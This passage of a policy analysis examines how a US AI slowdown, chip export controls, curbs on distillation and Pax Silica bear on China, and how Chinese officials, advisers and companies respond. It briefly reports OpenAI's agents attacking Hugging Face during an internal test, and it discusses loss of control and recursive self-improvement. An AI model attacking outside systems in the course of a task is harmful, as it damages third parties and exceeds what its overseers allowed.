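| **4 months** | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| **7 months** | 7 months | 10.5 months | 21 months |
| **12 months** | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| **24 months** | 24 months | 36 months | 72 months |

With a lead of four months over China, Amodei's extra year would require about 67 per cent of Chinese progress to depend on American progress, and two extra years would require about 83 per cent. With a lead of seven months, the shares fall to about 42 per cent and 71 per cent.

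Nobody knows the value of d. If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs keep up largely by harvesting American innovations, d is high, and an American slowdown would slow China considerably. Anthropic's account of distillation therefore makes a Western-only slowdown look less risky. If Chinese labs are right that they rely mainly on their own research, d is low, and the extra time is about as long as the lead.

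The longer delays in the table are probably too optimistic, because d is unlikely to stay constant. A follower can keep copying models the leader has already released, but it has less left to copy as it catches up. It may also have been catching up before the slowdown began, in which case it would close the gap sooner. NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite American restrictions.

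The leader can slow down without using up its whole lead. If it sped up again once half the lead was gone, it would gain half the delay. Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining by six weeks. If every American lab had stopped all its work for that long while Chinese labs carried on unaffected, the pause would have used up about a third of a four-month lead.

Amodei wants the United States to gain time and keep its lead, which requires China to slow down too. If export controls held China to three-quarters of the old pace, and China copied nothing, the United States could run at half speed and stay ahead for 16 months rather than eight, gaining eight months rather than four. At three-quarters speed, it would keep its lead for as long as the controls worked, but it would need four years to gain one.

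Anthropic's stated goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With d at 0, a lead of that size would provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for. But if American labs extend their lead by speeding up, they bring dangerous capabilities closer, and slowing down later only makes up for the time lost. The lead adds time only to the extent that it comes from slower progress in China.

### Holding back chips

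Export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers and make it harder for China to produce its own. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and they cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten restrictions on older lithography machines and their maintenance.

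The effect of a chip shortage could grow over time. Labs with more compute can run more experiments and find more efficient training methods. As AI systems take over more of the research, compute also determines how much of that work a lab can do. Executives at leading Chinese labs say the shortage of compute is a main constraint, according to Anthropic. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

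Critics worry that export controls encourage China to build up its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its large state programmes years before the controls and still has not caught up. However, some evidence supports the critics. President Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, and NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided it to develop its own sector. The Chinese government seems willing to accept less compute for now so that it can eventually stop depending on foreign chips.

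Chips also reach China despite the export controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. US officials and media outlets have said that DeepSeek trained a recent model on chips banned from export to China. Anthropic cites both cases. Both are unproven accusations, and they do not establish how many chips reach China illegally each year.

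Renting chips abroad is better documented, partly because for years it appeared to be legal. In October 2023 the US government banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether this covered rented computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not import.

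### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, depends on chips because it takes a lot of compute. Anthropic describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions and collect answers from American models in bulk. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities this way. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, saying that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington wants a monopoly, KNBA reports.

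Both sides are partly right. Distillation is a standard technique that a lab may freely use to make a smaller version of its own model, but the dispute is over using a competitor's model without permission. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because an American lab can see who queries its model but not what happens to the answers. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and presenting the answers as its own.

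Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that this kind of distillation is illegal, and wants American labs to share information about it with each other and the government. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. By mid-September, however, the Trump administration had not sanctioned the Chinese companies it believed were responsible.

Merchants on the shopping site Taobao sell access to Claude and pass customers' questions through servers abroad. Chinese regulators worry about the data that leaves the country this way, according to a Shanghai lawyer cited by NDTV. Beijing may therefore restrict the practice for its own reasons.

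If the United States blocked copying completely and Chinese labs found no substitute, the share d of their progress that comes from copying would disappear, rather than slow down along with the leader. With d at one half, China would advance at half its old pace, and American labs could slow to half speed without shrinking their lead. In practice, labs will always learn something from each other's published work, so curbs on distillation could achieve only part of this effect.

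### Pax Silica and the November chip rule

The United States already leads a group of countries that could help enforce such controls. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. By its June 2026 summit, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused, but he still considers it valuable.

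On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage (full text reprinted in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration does not name China (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026), but China's foreign ministry still objected to "exclusive groupings".

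The declaration contains no binding duties and no reference to slowing AI development. The signatories plan working groups on five subjects, including innovation-friendly policy, wider use of AI, and security. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the UAE's state news agency, WAM.

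Pax Silica's organisers want faster AI development. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the aim was to win the AI race. When India joined in February, an announcement carried in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) contrasted the group with "restrictive, fear-based" regulation. A government that wanted to use Pax Silica for a slowdown would first have to change the group's purpose.

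Pax Silica's membership is also an imperfect fit for a slowdown. Of the four places that matter most in the chip supply chain, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not. The Netherlands is nonetheless a member, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Qatar and the UAE signed, and both are monarchies, so the group is not quite the coalition of democracies that Amodei has in mind.

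On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to close the rental loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls from shipments of chips to the use of chips in data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

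The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Labs use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so a customer below the threshold would have far too few chips to train one. A data-centre company cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, because their capacity counts together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

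The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts to provide restricted access with its existing chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Companies that were serving Chinese customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain one or face future export restrictions. Intermediaries that train models for a restricted company are also covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

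Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. Singapore signed a declaration of partnership on the same day that Washington listed it as a risky destination. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new restrictions affecting two other signatories: a licence requirement for the UAE and tighter conditions for Israeli chip designers.

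The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had urged Congress to pass a law giving it authority over it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also identifies signs of a split within the government. The department's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

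Enforcement will depend on the countries where the chips are. Before the rule appeared, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that officials would have to monitor data centres across Southeast Asia and Japan, and that success would be a matter of degree. Washington has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

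With this rule, the US government has adopted much of what Amodei asked for on chips, but not the slowdown that the chip controls are supposed to protect. Trump attacked calls for government action to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. If Washington holds China back while letting American labs continue at full speed, the US lead may grow, but nobody gains extra time for safety research.

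### Would a bigger lead bring China to the table?

The main objection to Amodei's plan is that China has little reason to slow down alongside a country that is trying to keep it behind. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KNBA that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that political trust has to come before dialogue on sensitive technical matters. He said China would want the United States to lift export controls and remove Chinese companies from its trade blacklist. Bauschard raises a more serious concern about how China would react if the United States did gain an overwhelming advantage. A government that expected its rival to become unbeatable might take greater risks to prevent it.

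Anthropic argues the opposite, that talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead, because a large lead would give Washington leverage. A close race would pressure labs in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and make both governments reluctant to regulate. A long lead would also let American labs be careful even if the talks failed.

That last point is sound, and the calculation above supports it, but the claim about leverage is weaker. Export controls give Beijing a reason to agree to a slowdown only if Washington is prepared to relax them in exchange, and Amodei proposes to seek China's cooperation while "holding the line on export controls". The United States could offer its own restraint instead, but in a Western-only slowdown China would benefit from that restraint without agreeing to anything.

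China has leverage too. American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths for missiles and drones, so Washington has to avoid provoking new limits on them. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. Xi Jinping has already used rare earths to make Trump retreat from tariffs above 100 per cent and to block a proposed rule that would have extended American sanctions to many more Chinese companies. If the United States tightened its chip controls far enough to secure a two-year lead, it would probably face more of this pressure.

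Past talks do not settle the argument. The United States and China discussed AI in May 2024, when the American lead was comfortable, and again in September 2026, when it was much smaller. In the second talks they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents while the main export controls remained in force, so the controls do not rule out limited cooperation. But a slowdown would require China to give up progress while it is behind, which is a much larger concession than a hotline.

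## Why does the Chinese government oppose the slowdown that US companies propose?

Chinese officials object mainly to the terms of the American proposal and to the people making it. They accuse the companies of spreading fear and confrontation, and Chinese state media say the companies want to keep China behind. But Chinese leaders agree with Amodei more about the danger of AI than about how to respond to it. They have warned that people could lose control of AI, and in September 2026 a Chinese standards body named recursive self-improvement as a concern.

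### What officials have said

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official reply on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and urged all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

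In the remarks that Qi quotes, Guo did not say whether AI is advancing too fast, or whether China would consider a slowdown negotiated between the two governments. A Fortune report republished as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) counts Xi Jinping among the leaders who have rejected the idea, but it cites Guo's remarks, not Xi's. Faisal later wrote in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026) that the ministry had accused the companies of trying to preserve American supremacy. Guo's quoted remarks do not include that accusation, which appears in the state media's editorials.

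The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that same weekend in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries use talk of national security to deny others advanced technology, and that AI has become a new arena of rivalry between great powers. The Russian news site The Insider, citing the Washington Post, presents this as an attack on Amodei's plan. But the passage it quotes is about technology restrictions, and Chen probably wrote the article before he could have read the essay. The article is therefore weak evidence of what the security ministry thinks about a slowdown, though it is good evidence of how the ministry sees chip controls.

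Two weeks earlier, a less official source, the social media account Yuyuantantian, had set conditions for talks with Washington. The account is linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a post on the account demanded that the United States first prove that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post also called for both sides to decide together which issues are real security threats and which are only commercial competition.

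### What state media added

The editorials were much harsher than Guo. China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, called the proposal "self-serving" and described Amodei, Altman and Musk's support for it as a coordinated effort to preserve American dominance. Its editors argued that Washington had failed to stop China with restrictions on chips and equipment, and that the restrictions were now extending to software. They compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Yet the same editorial supported AI safety talks between the two governments, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports.

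The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV, its editors accused him of wanting to shut China out of global AI governance and warned that isolating China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. The warning is somewhat persuasive, since two groups of researchers who cannot share what they learn about failures will probably repeat some of each other's mistakes.

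Qi interviewed three Chinese commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought the companies needed an excuse for not gaining an overwhelming lead despite their huge investments. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries will treat the United States as it would treat them.

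### What advisers said in Hong Kong

The most detailed Chinese response came from academics and government advisers at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. They were responding to essays that Amodei and Altman had published two days earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarises the South China Morning Post's report on the panel.

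Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told the forum. He thinks regulators should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the whole field over any single worry. He would allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

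Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace of AI development. He wants evidence and market forces to set it, and he cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with continuing innovation. He also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents and suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as an incident.

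The moderator, Xue Lan, leads an institute for the international governance of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* adds that he thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun.

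Xue's warning is a problem for Gao's approach. A regulator that restricts only the systems that can exceed their design limits needs somebody to recognise those systems in time. If the developer finds out only after training, a restriction could still stop the model's release but not its creation. Amodei gives much the same reason for slowing every frontier model until evaluators have checked it. Gao's approach slows development less if dangerous systems are rare and easy to identify, but Amodei's is safer if they are common or hard to identify.

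### Does a slowdown protect American dominance?

The best evidence for this charge is Amodei's essay, in which he says he wants democracies to stay as far ahead as possible. But an American slowdown on its own would let China narrow the gap, and only the accompanying export controls and curbs on distillation would slow China down. China's complaint is therefore a strong objection to the controls, but not to the slowdown itself.

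The charge also implies more unity in the United States than there is. Trump rejected the slowdown on the same day as Guo's reply, writing that the country needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. Companies and officials do share the aim of staying ahead, as Qi's commentators reply, but the US government is not using a slowdown to contain China if it refuses to slow down.

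Ma's prediction that no company would slow down now looks doubtful. Anthropic reported a short postponement, and according to Faisal, Altman says OpenAI slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

How much China would lose from a joint slowdown depends on how far behind it is. Qi cites a figure from the 2026 Stanford AI Index that puts the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones. If that is right, China would give up little by slowing at the same time as the United States. The Artificial Analysis scores from late 2026 suggest a wider gap, which a joint slowdown would preserve for longer. The Global Times prefers the Stanford figure, although it supports Chinese suspicion less than the Artificial Analysis scores do.

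Commercial motives also do not make the companies wrong about the risk, and Bengio, who does not run a frontier lab, wants limits too.

### Do the chip controls show bad faith?

The US government introduced its main controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, well before these companies called for a slowdown, so the controls are weak evidence of the companies' motives. China could expect the controls to continue under the deal, since Amodei would keep them and the US government has tightened them since his first essay. Some analysts regard the controls as a slowdown already forced on China alone, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

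Amodei says openly that he wants both slower frontier AI development and a weaker China, so he is not acting in bad faith. The more accurate complaint is that the terms are one-sided, because China would accept a limit on its training and remain short of chips, while the United States has no such shortage.

Amodei's proposed federal law includes audits and outside evaluators, which are close to the conditions demanded in the Yuyuantantian post. If Congress passed such a law, the terms of a slowdown could be more equal and Beijing would have one less reason to refuse talks about the pace of AI development, though it would still object to the chip controls.

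### Is development a right?

Beijing had made this argument long before Amodei's essay. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, the government holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in 2026 that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers" (quoted by China Daily, 2026).

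China also has economic reasons to oppose a slowdown. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for growth, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not endanger it after spending years catching up. He said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, which leaves open how it would respond to one it had helped design.

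A right to development is a strong argument against denying countries AI altogether, but a weaker one against limiting the most powerful new models. Hospitals, factories and weather services could keep adopting existing AI during a pause in frontier training, and much of the benefit for poorer countries would come from that. Those countries would still lose some benefit because better models would arrive later. The right also has to be weighed against the interests of people in other countries, who would share the harm if a frontier system escaped control.

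Gong's comparison with aviation supports more restraint than he infers from it. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet when they find a fault. In March 2019 China's aviation authority was the first national regulator to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes in five months. Regulators, rather than market forces, decided when the aircraft could fly again. A similar rule for AI would resemble Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. The comparison does count against limits on training, since regulators let manufacturers design and build new aircraft as fast as they like. But unlike a parked aircraft, AI can do harm before it is deployed, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

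Gong's reliance on market forces is harder to defend. If each company gains customers by moving faster than is safe, the market rewards the behaviour that regulators need to prevent.

### Are rules drafted without China global?

China Daily is right that a framework without China would not be global, and Amodei does not claim otherwise. China Daily objects partly on grounds of fairness, since a country that joins late must either accept rules that others wrote or reopen them. The objection is also practical, because Beijing is more likely to enforce limits it helped to write.

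China's objection applies only when American companies or officials expect China to follow rules they drafted. It is not a reason for the United States to wait for China before regulating its own labs. China wrote its rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI without asking Washington.

### The dangers that Beijing acknowledges

Premier Li Qiang, China's second most senior leader, warned about loss of control before Amodei published his plan. At a World Economic Forum conference in Dalian, China, in June 2026, he spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and said there could be serious consequences if governance did not keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

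Xi used similar terms in Shanghai in July, when he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is "secure and controllable", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The phrase is ambiguous, because Chinese officials have long used it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers and that the state can supervise. The 2023 initiative is clearer and states that AI should always remain under human control.

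The AI safety governance framework contains the most specific warning. China's national standards agency issued the third edition on 14 September, the day of Guo's reply, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to the framework, AI shows a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. It says the possibility of progress exceeding "human anticipation and control demands attention and vigilance", The Straits Times reports. The new edition also covers autonomous agents and the cybersecurity threats that frontier models pose.

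Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume. The framework supports his claim as far as the risks are concerned. But it is guidance rather than law, and neither The Straits Times nor The News International reports that it limits training or the use of AI in research.

The framework could still lead to binding rules. China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says China has built up its AI regulation piece by piece, starting with a register of algorithms in 2022. She says regulators have shifted their focus this year from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take. Su thinks Beijing's central control over infrastructure and business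 could help it respond to an AI disaster faster than Washington, but Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control over AI.

These statements are better evidence of Chinese fears than the Western surveys and expert letters that modellers have used. But they do not show how the Chinese government weighs the danger against falling further behind, and its spending suggests that for now it gives more weight to growth.

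### What Beijing proposes instead

Beijing instead proposes expanding international cooperation and access to AI while managing risks as they appear. The 2023 initiative supports human control and risk-based testing, and opposes exclusive groups and technology barriers. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which the government released in July 2025, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" and calls for more computing infrastructure, shared data, common standards and risk assessment. Neither document proposes slowing AI development or capping its capabilities.

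China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when it released the action plan. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

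WAICO's legal status at the start of December is unclear. The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two. The members have nevertheless started work and held their first summit in Beijing. The organisation is based in Shanghai and has two governing bodies, a Council and a Secretariat, as the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains.

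The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's tasks are to help members exchange technology and experience, align their national strategies and technical standards, run joint research and training, and bring AI into industry and medicine. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI services and the promotion of safe, ethical AI among the organization's aims. None of these published tasks would limit how fast or how far a member develops AI.

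Members seem to want access above all. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian diplomat called for affordable computing power and models for every country, and Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Xi has separately promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and promised 30 countries an AI-based weather warning system. Such help is more useful to a government with no frontier lab than a limit on models it cannot build.

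The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that none of WAICO's original signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. China Daily's argument about rules made without China therefore applies to WAICO too, although Beijing has invited other countries to join, while Amodei's plan would deliberately keep China behind. WAICO could not bind American labs even if its members voted for a slowdown, but it could influence them indirectly if enough countries adopted its technical standards and made foreign suppliers follow them.

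### Chinese scientists who support limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported much stricter limits than their government has. Several take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

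A later agreement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explains how such limits could work. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

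This approach falls between Gao's and Amodei's. Most development would continue at full speed, as Gao wants, but a lab that could not prove its most advanced system safe would have to hold it back. The thresholds are meant to address the problem Xue raised, because they apply before anyone knows that a model is dangerous. But they still depend on tests that detect capabilities reliably, and according to the statement, testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model.

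Two participants, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, went further and signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Yao is a Tsinghua computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in the field, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their signatures show that support for such a ban extends beyond the West and beyond American companies with a lead to protect. They signed as individuals and did not commit the Chinese government.

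Scientists who favour limits have access to the leadership, but it is hard to tell how much they influence it. Xue, who has also taken part in the dialogues, chaired the expert committee that wrote China's national principles for AI governance in 2019. Xi sent Yao a personal letter in 2024, but it praised his teaching and research and did not discuss AI safety. Scientists may have influenced the framework's warning about recursive self-improvement, which came more than two years after the Beijing red lines, but by then the subject was also familiar from American labs and the news. Advisers who put development first have access too. Gao lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in 2018, and the position he took in Hong Kong is closer to what the government has done.

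## What would a pause ask of Chinese AI companies?

A pause would require Chinese companies to stop training models above an agreed limit and to let others check that they had stopped. It would come while they are expanding. Ten leading Chinese AI companies released 16 new models in September 2026, the month of Amodei's first essay, according to a Nikkei count reported by United Daily News (2026). Many were small, cheap models that a limit on the largest training runs would not affect. But on 22 September Alibaba announced plans for a Qwen model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with about 2.4 trillion in its August flagship. A pause would probably force it to shelve that plan. Alibaba may never build the model anyway. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

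### How the companies pay for their work

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi pay for AI out of established businesses in shopping, advertising, games and phones, so they could survive a long pause. The startups depend much more on their next model.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work. By October 2026 it was close to raising $12 billion, and Moonshot had just closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January. It had $105 million in revenue in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investors who pay about 600 times revenue expect very fast growth, and a pause would disappoint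 them.

The startups also earn little from each user because they compete on price. One complex task cost 3 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026). Low prices have brought the startups customers. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese companies handled 48 per cent of requests in one week of October on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together handled 40.3 per cent. American models still attract more spending in most task categories, according to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

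### Where the chips come from

Chinese labs have trained mainly on American chips, whether bought, rented abroad or allegedly smuggled, but domestic chips are a growing alternative. In September, iFlytek and China Telecom released models they had trained on Chinese chips. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports that Huawei's Ascend chips could run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day its weights were published in November. Running a model is much easier than training one, so this is not evidence that Huawei could supply a frontier training run. But the more Chinese labs train on Chinese chips, the less other governments can limit them by restricting chip exports, and the more a pause depends on Beijing.

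### Why most of them publish their weights

Open weights help a Chinese company win foreign customers who would not send their data to China. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told The Business Times that the United States lacks a good competing model that is both cheap and under the user's control. Publishing weights probably also suits a lab that is short of chips, since customers supply their own hardware.

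Moonshot can still earn money from K3.1 Pro. Its licence requires a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The government encourages openness too. Premier Li Qiang praised open source at the World Internet Conference in November, and ministers from 20 countries agreed there to cooperate on it, Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Support for openness has limits, however. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights.

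### How Beijing can bind a lab

The Chinese state has a hold over a lab at almost every stage of its work, but most of its written rules concern release.

| Stage | What Beijing can use | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Informal instructions, control of imports | Yes, indirectly |
| Training | Rules on data | Only the choice of data |
| Launch to the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration | No |
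| Release abroad | Draft export ban | No |
| After a serious incident | Duty to report to the authorities | No |
| Any stage | Party organisations, state shareholdings, investigations | It could |

Before a company offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public, it must register the system by testing it, submitting the results and waiting for the regulator's approval. AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, compares the process to licensing. Its *2024 in Review* reports that officials registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302. The tests mostly cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and a 2024 standard lists 31 risks to check, from subversion to commercial fraud. The underlying rules, issued in July 2023, require lawful training data but exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A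 lab could therefore train a far more powerful model for internal use without registering it.

China is still writing its rules on releasing models abroad. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that models officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on overseas deployment. Such a ban could stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, but they would still be free to build stronger models and use them in China.

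Restricting compute is a more direct way to limit training. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Officials did this to help domestic chipmakers, but they could use the same power to enforce a cap on training.

The Chinese Communist Party can influence companies without publishing a rule. Chinese law requires companies to let Party organisations operate inside them, and a state-backed fund has held 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, with a right to name a director. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. With this much power over companies, the government could probably order a dozen labs to stop a training run.

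Beijing might not be able to confirm that AI companies had obeyed a pause, since local governments compete to attract them and some labs train abroad. It also has economic reasons not to impose one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggests that Beijing has wanted to avoid overregulating AI because of the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

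### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The commitments cover safety teams, rigorous testing of models, protection of data and infrastructure, transparency and safety research. They carry more official weight than an ordinary industry pledge because the alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry.

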